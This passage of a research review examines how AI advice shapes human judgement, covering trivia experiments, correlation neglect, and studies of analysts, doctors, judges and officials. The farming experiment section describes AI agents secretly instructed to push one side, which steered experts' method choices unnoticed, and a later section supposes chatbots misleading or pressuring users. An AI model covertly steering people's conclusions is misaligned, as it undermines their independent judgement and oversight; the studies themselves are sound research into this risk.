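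Their third experiment, with 450 people, provides better evidence of carelessness. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each question whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent in the group without pay or feedback, and followed slightly more of its right answers. So at least some participants could spot the errors when they had a reason to look. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, which would have shown people that the chatbot was often wrong.

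In an experiment with 485 people, a time limit of 30 seconds per question lowered accuracy overall but did not measurably change how well participants told right advice from wrong. Participants who said they trusted AI more followed more wrong answers, and those who did better on a short intelligence test followed fewer. The chatbot's errors also had less effect on people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes four experiments in which advisers argued for right or wrong answers. Three of them included a questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion, and low need for cognition was the part of it most clearly linked to being persuaded.

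Shaw and Nave's results come from seven puzzles answered in a single session, and the chatbot's errors were the ones people find most tempting. Odd-looking errors would probably have persuaded fewer people. A page from the business school where both researchers work (Wharton Executive Education, 2026) presents their view that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do, but seven puzzles cannot establish such a general claim.

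### Giving up on "I don't know"

Declining to answer is often the best choice for somebody who does not know, but Shaw and Nave did not measure whether people did so. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) measured this in five experiments with 3,132 people. The researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would be likely to invent an answer. The model they used, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong.

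In the first experiment, with 314 people, participants without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, compared with 6 per cent for those who could ask the model. The model failed to respond to about one request in ten, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 310 new people and showed them answers saved from the first one. The share of questions participants declined to answer fell from 44 per cent to 3 per cent.

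The other three experiments also tested whether money made a difference. Half of the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining. The fourth of the five experiments, with 843 people, reminded them of this rule at every question. The table shows the outcomes per 100 questions, with wrong answers calculated by subtracting right answers and refusals from 100.

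| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 28 | 40 | 32 |
| AI available, no money at stake | 11 | 87 | 2 |
| No AI, money at stake | 27 | 32 | 41 |
| AI available, money at stake | 16 | 76 | 8 |

When no money was at stake, access to the model raised wrong answers by 47 per 100 questions. Refusals to answer fell by 30 and right answers by 17. The fall in right answers matters most, because it means that some people gave up an answer they knew, or would have guessed correctly, for the model's wrong one. Across all the conditions without money at stake, accuracy was 27.5 per cent without AI and 9.2 per cent with it.

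People were more careful when money was at stake. They asked the model for help on an average of 4.53 of the six questions, compared with 5.27 when nothing was at stake, and they got more questions right. They still did badly. At the rates in the table, a participant with access to the model would lose an average of 36 cents over six questions, compared with 3 cents for one without it. The basic fee for taking part was only £0.30.

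Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of money on refusals, but found no evidence of this in any of the three experiments. An earlier experiment, with 812 people, mentioned the payment rule only at the start, and money had no measurable effect on refusals. Its participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Without money at stake, average confidence was 29.6 for people working alone and 75.9 for people who could ask the model.

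In the last experiment, with 853 people, the model's answer appeared without anyone asking for it, as AI summaries now do in search engines. Refusals fell from 35 per cent to 1 per cent when no money was at stake, and from 39 per cent to 7 per cent when it was. The effect therefore does not depend on people choosing to consult AI, so it does not come only from those who already trust it.

These results do not show how often AI misleads people in ordinary use, because the researchers picked questions that the model would get wrong. When they tried the questions on stronger models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash), those models were often right, except on the hardest question, which was about the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy. The researchers deliberately used a weak model to separate the effect of having an answer available from the benefit of having a good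 one.

The researchers also argue that the fall in refusals cannot be sensible delegation, since the advice was usually wrong, but the participants did not know that. Someone who believes a chatbot is usually right has little reason to decline a question once she has its answer, and if it were reliable, she would be right to accept it. The participants' trust was misplaced on these questions, but whether it was unreasonable depends on what they had learned from using chatbots before, which the researchers did not measure.

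In an interview with IBM Think, Valerio Capraro, one of the researchers, said that the participants seemed to be "outsourcing the judgment altogether". He contrasted this with the usual finding that people move only part of the way towards a human adviser's advice. The comparison is a little unfair to the participants, because people can move partway towards someone else's numerical estimate but not when the question is whether a uniform is red or green. On that kind of question, even a modest preference for the model's answer leads people to adopt it completely.

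### Advice that contradicts a person's own answer

AI advice does not always make people more confident. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment with 440 people by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School in Canada. Participants each talked briefly with another player and decided how much money to give that player. They then predicted how much the other player had given in return and rated their confidence in the prediction. After seeing an estimate labelled as coming from AI, they made a final prediction and rated their confidence again.

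The researchers, not an AI system, produced the estimate by setting it above or below each participant's first prediction, so that it always differed. Participants were less confident afterwards, and confidence fell most among those who rejected the advice.

This fits the other experiments better than it seems to. The film questions were so hard that many people had no answer of their own, and the model supplied one. In Soleimanof and Neufeld's experiment, everybody had already committed to a prediction, and the advice was evidence against it. A person who then adopts the AI estimate has a new answer with some support, while a person who keeps her own can reasonably feel less sure, because a supposedly expert source has disputed it.

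People can also be influenced by advice they reject. Somebody who keeps her first prediction has a weight of advice of 0, so the usual measure counts her as unaffected. But if the advice made her less sure of a good prediction, she may hedge or give way the next time somebody challenges it.

Some participants' confidence tended to be high when they were right and low when they were wrong. Among them, 48 per cent of those with low confidence moved towards the advice, compared with 14 per cent of those with high confidence. Confidence made less difference to whether people took the advice when it was a poor guide to their accuracy.

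Every group in the experiment received advice, so part of the fall in confidence may have come from being asked the same question twice. The participants were also predicting a stranger's generosity, which few people would expect an AI system to know much about. Advice on a medical or technical question might have lowered their confidence more.

### When a person and an AI system make the same mistake

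People feel surer of an answer when an AI system agrees with them. That agreement should add less to their confidence if they and the system tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose an AI system answers 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly, and a person working alone answers 70 per cent correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 63 questions out of 100 (0.9 × 0.7) and both are wrong on 3 (0.1 × 0.3), so they agree on 66 questions and are right on about 95 per cent of those. If they are just as accurate but are both wrong on 8 questions out of 100, perhaps because they learned from the same sources, they agree on 76 questions and are right on 68 of those, or about 89 per cent.

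| Out of 100 questions | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 63 | 68 |
| Both wrong | 3 | 8 |
| Only the AI system right | 27 | 22 |
| Only the person right | 7 | 2 |
| Agreed answers that are right | 63 of 66 (95%) | 68 of 76 (89%) |

When a person and an AI system tend to make the same errors, an answer they agree on is right about 89 per cent of the time, which is no better than the system's accuracy alone. This is because the person agrees with the system about as often when it is wrong as when it is right.

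Someone who wrongly assumes that the errors are independent will think an agreed answer has a 4.5 per cent chance of being wrong, when the chance is really 10.5 per cent. In the earlier example, where a user pays $8 to check for an error that would cost $100, a check is worth making only if the chance of error is above 8 per cent. She will therefore skip a check that is worth making, because the system seems to have confirmed her answer.

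Correlation neglect means treating overlapping information as if it were independent. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) model it mathematically in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*. One of the researchers, Amine Bennouna, compares the effect to an echo chamber, in which a person hears her own view repeated and mistakes the repetition for new evidence (quoted in Infobae, *El MIT creó un modelo que predice cuándo la IA mejora*, 2026).

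Correlation neglect can change a person's answer as well as their confidence. Suppose a doctor is deciding whether a patient has a broken wrist, and we score the evidence in points. A faint line on the X-ray counts 2 points for a fracture, and the patient's easy movement counts 3 points against, so she correctly leans towards no fracture by 1 point. An AI system that has only the X-ray then reports a fracture, with a strength of 2 points. If she adds this to her total, she leans towards a fracture by 1 point. The system's report contained no new evidence, but she has now counted the X-ray twice and reached the wrong conclusion.

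Kong and colleagues use a similar calculation with many pieces of evidence. Let λ be the share of the AI system's evidence that the person already has, and let β be her trust in the system, where 1 means that she gives its evidence full weight. H and A stand for the strength of the person's evidence and the system's. If she ignores the overlap completely, she does worse with the system than without it when both of these hold:

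λ > 1 − β/2

A < H × (β + 2λ − 2)/β

If a decision-maker fully trusts the system, it can harm her judgement only when the overlap between its evidence and hers exceeds one half. If the overlap is 0.9, the system does harm when its evidence is less than 0.8 times as strong as hers. More trust makes harm more likely, because she gives more weight to evidence she has already counted. Distrust can therefore protect people from a weak system that mostly repeats what they know.

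The loss of accuracy is small, however. Under the model's formula, a person who is right 76 per cent of the time alone, and who fully trusts a system that is right 65 per cent of the time, will be right about 75 per cent of the time with its advice if the overlap is 0.9. At that overlap, no other system would lower her accuracy noticeably more. The advice can do much more damage to her sense of how much she knows. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models numerical estimates. Under its formula, a person with no other information gains no accuracy by averaging her own forecast with an equally good one based on exactly the same data. If she believes the two forecasts are independent, she will think that averaging them has halved her expected squared error.

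Correlation neglect may help explain the confidence of Shaw and Nave's participants. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that people tend to think of first, so somebody who had already thought of 10 cents for the ball could easily have taken the same answer from the chatbot as confirmation. This remains a guess, because the researchers did not record what participants thought before they consulted the chatbot.

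### Rejecting good advice

When Kong and colleagues turned to data, they found people making the opposite mistake. They used ChatBench, a dataset from an earlier experiment in which 643 online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, each with help from either GPT-4o or the smaller, weaker Llama-3.1-8b. They analysed 2,199 cases in which a worker answered alone, then saw the model's answer and gave a final one.

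Access to a model raised workers' accuracy from 61.2 to 82.4 per cent, but they gave the models' evidence only about a quarter of the weight that a perfectly rational person would have. Workers did not completely ignore the overlap between that evidence and their own, although the researchers could not tell from the data how well they allowed for it. The researchers estimated that workers already had about 7 per cent of GPT-4o's evidence and 13 per cent of Llama's, far below the level at which double counting does harm in the researchers' own model.

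Workers with GPT-4o got 85.1 per cent of the questions right, but GPT-4o alone got 88.4 per cent. When it disagreed with a worker's first answer, the worker switched about 70 per cent of the time. The researchers calculated that a rule choosing whichever answer was more likely to be right would have switched 92 per cent of the time and raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. This gain comes from a simulation, although Infobae presents it as a result of adjusting people's trust, and nobody has shown that real workers could be trained to make those choices. The same rule would have made workers with Llama slightly less accurate. Those workers could read the model's answer and judge whether it made sense, while the rule used only the worker's confidence and the model's accuracy on each question.

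People reject good advice in other experiments too. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that participants overrode AI advice in 30.5 per cent of cases, made up of 20.8 per cent where the advice was right and 9.7 per cent where it was wrong. Overriding the advice therefore caused more than twice as many errors as it corrected. These totals also depend on how often the system was right, so they do not show that people were more likely to reject right advice than wrong advice.

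Researchers at the University of Milano-Bicocca found that people fell furthest short of making the best use of advice when the adviser was very good. They attribute this to people accepting that an adviser knows more than they do on average, but deciding that the case in front of them is an exception. Telling participants how accurate they and the adviser were did not solve the problem.

Experiments can find overreliance or underreliance depending on how often the advice is wrong. Suppose a person accepts three quarters of the advice that contradicts her, whether it is right or wrong. A researcher who gives her only wrong advice will conclude that she trusts AI too much, because she accepts 75 per cent of it, while one who gives her only right advice will conclude that she trusts AI too little, because she rejects 25 per cent. Making her more trusting or more sceptical in general would reduce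 one kind of error and increase the other.

People can make fewer errors of both kinds, following wrong advice and rejecting right advice, only if they can tell good advice from bad, and most participants in these experiments were poor at that. In Shaw and Nave's experiment on time pressure, the group without a time limit followed 80.3 per cent of the chatbot's right answers and 74.6 per cent of its wrong ones. Pay and feedback in their third experiment improved participants' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, by contrast, richer displays of the AI advice changed how often participants followed it when it was right, but did not measurably help them override it when it was wrong.

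## Do experts resist the influence better?

Most people in the experiments on wrong advice were answering puzzles or trivia outside any field they knew well. Professionals working in their own field can recognise many wrong answers, and they often have a view before an AI system offers one. Studies of analysts, doctors, judges and officials suggest that these advantages help against plain mistakes, though less than professionals tend to assume. They seem to help much less with judgement calls, where there is no error to catch.

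### Analysts and judgement calls

The farming experiment by Herdagdelen and colleagues is the clearest test of influence on judgement calls. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report, the researchers recruited 61 analysts with experience in causal inference. Of these, 50 used Claude Code and 11 chose to work without an agent.

The analysts had to make four decisions about method before they could recommend anything. Besides choosing a measure of yield, they had to decide how to estimate the programme's effect. They could compare yields in and out of the programme after adjusting for other differences between the farms, or compare how much each group's yields had changed over time. They also had to decide whether to assess the programme for the whole cooperative or only for the enrolled farms, and whether to count every farm equally or give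 more weight to farms that produced more.

An analyst's choice of method can determine the recommendation. Suppose a farming programme raises the harvest by 1 per cent on each of nine small farms and by 11 per cent on one large farm, which grows half the crop. The average gain is 2 per cent if every farm counts equally and 6 per cent if farms are weighted by production. If the programme pays for itself only above 4 per cent, an analyst who uses the first figure will recommend closing it, and one who uses the second will recommend extending it. Neither has made a mistake, because the first figure is the average gain per farm and the second is the gain in the total harvest.

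In *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026), each agent had hidden instructions to argue for a particular side. It had to stay honest, not tamper with the data, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. A coin flip assigned the sides, so any difference in choices between analysts whose agents were assigned opposite sides was due to the agents or to chance.

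The gap was 72 percentage points, and analysts matched the agent's lean 86 per cent of the time. If no analyst chose an option just to go against the agent, the coin flip settled an average of 72 per cent of the choices, because in those cases the analyst would have followed the agent whichever way it leaned. In the other 28 per cent, the analyst would have picked the same option regardless, and half of those choices matched the lean by chance, which accounts for the remaining 14 points of the 86 per cent match rate.

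Even analysts who had already taken a side often followed the agent. They switched 60 per cent of the time when it argued for the other option, compared with 6 per cent when it agreed with them. The 6 per cent is an estimate of how often analysts change their minds for other reasons, so the agent caused most of the switching when it disagreed.

Analysts who had already taken a side were influenced less by the agent. Herdagdelen and colleagues estimate the effect of the agent's lean at 53 points for these analysts, compared with 72 points across all the analytical decisions. This does not prove that stating a view first makes people more resistant, because the analysts who spoke up early may have cared more about the question.

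The agent had less effect on the final recommendation. When it leaned towards extending the programme to all farms, 54 per cent of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36 per cent when it leaned the other way. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that the difference was statistically significant in a simple comparison (p = 0.037) but not in the researchers' main model, which adjusted for participants' characteristics (p = 0.069). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the agent had no influence. Both values come from one-sided tests, which look only for an effect in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would roughly double them. With only 50 people, the trial could not distinguish a modest effect from none.

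The agent could also influence the recommendation indirectly. According to Mediafax, the researchers explain the weaker effect by the recommendation's close dependence on the numerical result and on a threshold set for the programme. But the agent had already influenced the methods that produced the number. In an exploratory analysis that was not planned in advance, the leans on the four analytical decisions correctly predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations to extend or discontinue the programme, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common recommendation. If this result holds up in a larger trial, a manager who checks only whether the recommendation follows from the figures will miss most of the agent's influence.

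The agent had less success getting analysts to contradict their own figures. Analysts were 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that went against their estimate when the agent favoured that policy, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.110).

### How the analysts explained their choices

After the task, the analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately, so they had paid attention. Of the analysts, 52 per cent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Those who had followed the agent closely were about as confident in their conclusions as the others. When the researchers asked for reasons, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, though few mentioned the agent.

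TecnoAndroid objects that following a convincing and methodologically sound argument does not mean giving up one's intellectual independence. This is fair, since an analyst who accepts a good case for weighting farms by production has done nothing wrong. But an equally good case existed for the other option, and the coin flip decided which one she heard. Even if each analyst reasoned well about the arguments in front of her, the group's conclusions would still have depended on chance.

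The analyst was not necessarily being dishonest by leaving the agent out of the explanation. People who justify a method usually give the reasons for it, not where they heard them. But a manager reading the explanation would take it for the analyst's independent judgement, and might treat the agent's analysis and the analyst's approval as two separate opinions.

Experts gave unreliable accounts of what influenced them long before language models existed. *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes a study in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, yet the listed prices influenced their valuations as much as they influenced undergraduates' valuations. The students admitted this, while the agents mostly denied it and said they had relied on the property's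 features and their professional judgement.

### How far the farming experiment generalises

The researchers deliberately gave the agents strong leanings to measure the effect, and an ordinary agent may argue less consistently for one side. All the options were defensible, so the 86 per cent figure does not measure how often the same analysts would have accepted a clearly bad one. The trial used one task, one model and a fictional cooperative, and no farmer stood to lose from a poor recommendation. It had no group of novices, so it shows that experts can be influenced, but not whether they are more or less easily influenced than other people.

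Cornelißen notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registering a plan in advance stops researchers from choosing their tests after seeing the results, so registering late weakens that safeguard. The delay matters little for a gap of 72 points, but more for the borderline result on the final recommendation.

The 11 people who worked without an agent did worse in other ways. Six of them made serious methodological errors, compared with 3 of the 50 who used one, and their median time was 90 minutes instead of 65. They had chosen to work alone and had less experience on average, so the agent may not explain these differences. Still, an agent could plausibly reduce plain mistakes while influencing judgement calls, and an employer who looked only at the error rate would miss that influence.

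### Scientists

Analysts working without AI have biases of their own. *Yes, Science Has a Political Bias Problem*, by Breznau and Borjas, describes a project that gave 73 research teams the same data and asked them whether immigration reduces support for social programmes. Of the more than 1,200 statistical models the teams estimated, more than half showed no clear effect, a quarter suggested that immigration reduces support, and 17 per cent suggested that it increases support.

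The organisers had asked the researchers beforehand whether immigration laws should be stricter or looser. The organisers' first analysis found that these opinions made no difference to the results after accounting for the teams' choice of methods. Borjas then found that teams tended to choose methods that pushed the result towards their own views, for example when deciding whether to measure immigration as a level at one moment or as a flow over time. The average effect was small, but only teams with a given bias used the most extreme combinations of methods in its favour.

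In the farming experiment too, the agent's lean affected the recommendation mainly through the methods. Together, the two studies suggest that an agent partly replaces an analyst's bias with another one. This could be an improvement for an analyst with strong views, but it creates a different problem when many teams use the same system.

Requarth points out that nobody has yet tracked scientists who use AI in their own field to see whether their thinking shifts without their noticing. He began to worry when a senior neuroscientist told him that AI feedback on her grant proposals did not affect her thinking because her mind was active while she read it. He accepts that she can probably tell when a suggestion is scientifically wrong, but argues that noticing a change in her sense of the problem is a different skill. A researcher can reject every suggestion and still spend the afternoon on a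 weakness the system identified instead of one it missed.

He concedes that scientists may be more resistant than the people in existing studies, because science may attract people with suitable habits of mind. But knowing about AI does not seem to be enough. In one study he cites, participants answered questions from a law school admission test with ChatGPT, and those who knew more about AI were more confident but judged their own performance less accurately.

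More scientists are being exposed to this kind of influence. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports that, of 1,260 social scientists surveyed in February and March 2026, 81 per cent had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20 per cent had adopted coding agents, which write and run the analysis themselves. Researchers at top universities were 40 per cent more likely than others to use these agents.

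Expertise does help people get results from these agents. In a separate study of how people use Claude Code, Anthropic found that users who knew the subject of the work succeeded more often and recovered more easily from errors and misunderstandings. Programming skill mattered less. The study also found that people mostly decide what to build and let the agent decide how. That division makes sense for a website, where the owner can see whether the page works. In data analysis, though, deciding how includes choosing the measure and the comparison group, and the farming analysts followed the agent on those judgement calls.

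### Doctors

Doctors face judgement calls too, but most experiments on them use cases with a known diagnosis. The results show that training protects doctors from some bad advice, but far from all of it.

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists assessed 79.7 per cent of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. Experience therefore reduced the gap from about 60 points to 37, but the most experienced radiologists still misjudged most cases in which the suggestion was wrong.

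Comparing experts who receive right suggestions with experts who receive wrong ones combines the benefit of the first with the harm of the second. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) measured the two separately by having their 457 clinicians also diagnose some cases without AI. Unaided, the clinicians correctly identified the cause of a patient's breathing failure 73 per cent of the time. Predictions from an ordinary AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3. One of the biases was to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, which a clinician might have been expected to notice.

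In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had already taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o alongside their usual references. One group's recommendations were all sound, while the researchers inserted errors into three of the other group's six.

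Doctors who received the faulty recommendations scored 73.3 per cent, compared with 84.9 per cent in the other group, and the gap was 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. If the whole gap came from the three altered cases, the doctors scored about 28 points lower on those. The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may be due to losing good help rather than receiving bad help. Even so, doctors did much worse when the model was wrong, although they had recently practised criticising a model's output and were free to ignore it.

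The most skilled professionals may gain the least from advice. Requarth cites a study of 50 professionals who read the same kind of mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled became significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used the tool. A plausible reason is that the tool left some of those cancers unmarked, which reassured readers who would otherwise have looked harder.

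Doctors also underuse good advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists AI predictions for chest X-rays. The system was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but access to its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. The radiologists gave the system's evidence too little weight compared with their own. They also treated the two as independent although both came from the same image, the correlation neglect that Kong and colleagues modelled. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, it would usually be better to give each case either to a radiologist or to the system than to have them work together.

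Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024) found a similar waste with a language model in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. They randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose cases with or without GPT-4 in addition to their usual references. The median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who did not have it. The researchers wrote the prompt for GPT-4 when it worked alone, and a doctor's hurried question would probably have produced a worse answer, so some of the waste may come from how doctors asked rather than from rejecting its advice.

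These results are consistent with those on faulty advice if doctors are poor at judging which recommendations to trust. Doctors would then, like the public, seem too trusting in studies where researchers plant errors and too skeptical in studies where the model is excellent.

### Judges

Judges depart from algorithmic advice more openly than doctors do. Many American courts give judges a risk score, which predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another offence. Kentucky's experience with default release showed that judges can return to their old habits even when the law makes the algorithm's recommendation the default.

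Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) studied sentencing in Virginia in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*. Risk scores influenced the judges, who gave longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores. But the judges seemed to use the scores less over time, and Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Part of the explanation was that judges were lenient with young defendants, who have high scores because young people reoffend more.

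This departure is not clearly underreliance. A judge can accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think that youth makes him less blameworthy, or that prison would do him more lasting damage. The judges made poor use of the advice if the only goal was to reduce reoffending, but sentencing has other purposes too.

Bail decisions are easier to assess because the law gives them a narrower purpose. However, nobody learns whether a detained defendant would have missed a court date or committed a crime if released. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang developed a way round this problem by comparing judges who receive similar cases but release defendants at different rates. They found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were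 no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm when they overrode it.

Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2024) evaluated an algorithm less favorably in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, they randomly chose the cases in which a judge would see a risk assessment and its recommendation. Seeing them did not significantly improve decisions about cash bail, and following the algorithm without a judge would have produced worse decisions. The two studies concern different courts and tools, so both can be right. Together they suggest that a judge's readiness to override an algorithm is a poor guide to whether the overrides are good.

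Judges who resist algorithms can still be swayed by irrelevant influences. Requarth describes an experiment in which German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before choosing a sentence, and the number rolled affected their choice. Judges may therefore resist risk scores because they object to the source or to what the score measures, not because they are unusually hard to influence. A chatbot's summary of a case file would meet less of that resistance, since it need not look like an attempt to tell the judge what to do.

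### Civil servants

An official who follows an algorithm in some cases and not in others may do so for bad reasons. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) use the term selective adherence for following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about the person concerned. They tested for it in three experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. Participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance, from an algorithm or a human expert, and decided about the teacher's contract.

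In an experiment with 904 people, participants were more likely to follow a negative prediction when it concerned a teacher from an ethnic minority. The difference was about the same whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. None of the experiments found that participants favoured the algorithm over an equivalent human prediction.

The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not find selective adherence, so the experiments give no direct evidence that civil servants use algorithms in this way. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority, relying partly on an algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, many of whom had an immigrant background. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. Civil servants may also be less prone to this bias than the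 public, or they may have known what researchers hoped to see.

Field evidence from courts is more worrying. Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) compared Black and white defendants in Kentucky with similar moderate risk scores. Judges were more likely to override the recommendation of release without cash bail when the defendant was Black. The data could not include everything a judge saw in court, but the pattern is consistent with selective adherence.

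Selective adherence can produce unequal treatment even if the system errs equally often for each group. Suppose a fraud detector wrongly flags 10 honest applicants in each of two groups. If officials accept 9 of these flags in one group and 6 in the other, they wrongly refuse 50% more honest applicants in the first group. An audit of the detector alone would not reveal this difference.

Professionals also tend to follow advice that confirms what they already think, whether or not a stereotype is involved. In *'Just Like I Thought'* (2023), Friso Selten, Marcel Robeer and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen tested a mock predictive policing system on Dutch police officers. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition, and explanations of the recommendations made no difference. This tendency protects people from a faulty system, but a good system will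 seldom correct an officer's mistakes. By the definition of influence used here, a recommendation that an officer follows only when she already agrees with it has no influence on her decision.

Some officials are better at resisting an AI system's errors. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A technical fault had made the system show wrong scores for some families. Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

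The hotline staff could do this without knowing about the fault because they had information the score lacked, including what the caller had told them. The Polish job centre clerks also had information of their own, from meeting clients in person, but they worked under time pressure and had reasons to fear overriding the score. Having independent information probably matters more than general scepticism, provided that staff have the time and freedom to act on it. Participants who answered the film questions but could not remember a uniform's colour had no such information to check the model's answer against.

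### Loss of skill

Experts can resist bad advice only while they keep the skills to recognise it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Four centres in Poland had introduced a system that marks possible adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, but some examinations still took place without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the system arrived with those from the three months after.

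The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the system arrived and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But the study was not randomised, and the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Doctors may also have reserved the system for certain patients, or been busier in the later months. The result justifies a randomised study but does not yet prove that the system reduced the doctors' skill.

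Even if the loss is real, a clinic might still be better off with the system, because doctors generally find more adenomas while it is on. Suppose it raises detection by 8 points when in use and lowers unaided detection by 6. If s is the share of examinations that use it, the clinic gains overall when

8 × s > 6 × (1 − s)

This holds when s is above 6/14, or about 43 per cent. A clinic that uses the system in most examinations would find more adenomas overall than before, but fewer whenever the system failed.

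The effect on skill may begin much sooner than three months. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. After about ten minutes of AI help, people who lost access to it performed worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. The participants were not professionals working in their own field. The drop is also more likely to reflect a change in motivation than a lost ability, since few people forget arithmetic in ten minutes. Liu and colleagues suggest that people come to expect immediate answers.

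Relying on AI may harm newcomers to a profession more than experts, because newcomers may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 software engineers, most of them junior, complete a task with an unfamiliar programming library. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a later quiz about the library, compared with 67 per cent for those who worked without one. Engineers who asked the assistant to explain concepts scored better than those who had it write the code, but they chose how to use it and may have been keener to learn.

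## What influence do chatbots have in ordinary conversations?

In the studies described so far, researchers chose the tasks, but people who use a chatbot at home choose their own topics. Many ask about relationships, health or politics, and often there is no right answer to judge the advice against. Researchers have studied these conversations by analysing chatbot records and running experiments in which a chatbot flatters people or argues with them.

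### Situational disempowerment

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. Because the conversations were private, AI models did most of the reading. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as routine coding, and a stronger one rated the rest on scales from "none" to "severe".

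The study's central idea is situational disempowerment. A person is situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements do not reflect her own values, or her actions conflict with those values. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince her that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there. It might get the facts right but pressure her into putting the economy above conservation, although conservation matters more to her. Or she might know the facts and what she values, but ask the chatbot to draft a public comment because she is in a hurry, and submit a text that misstates her position.

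Unlike overreliance, this concept can apply to judgement calls with no right answer, because it compares a person's choice with their own values. But it is hard to say which values are the person's own. If a chatbot gives someone a good argument for caring more about local jobs and they change their mind, one observer might call that pressure and another might call it learning. Sharma and colleagues use "values" to mean lasting principles, not passing preferences, and think people have to discover their values for themselves, so an outside observer has little basis for judging.

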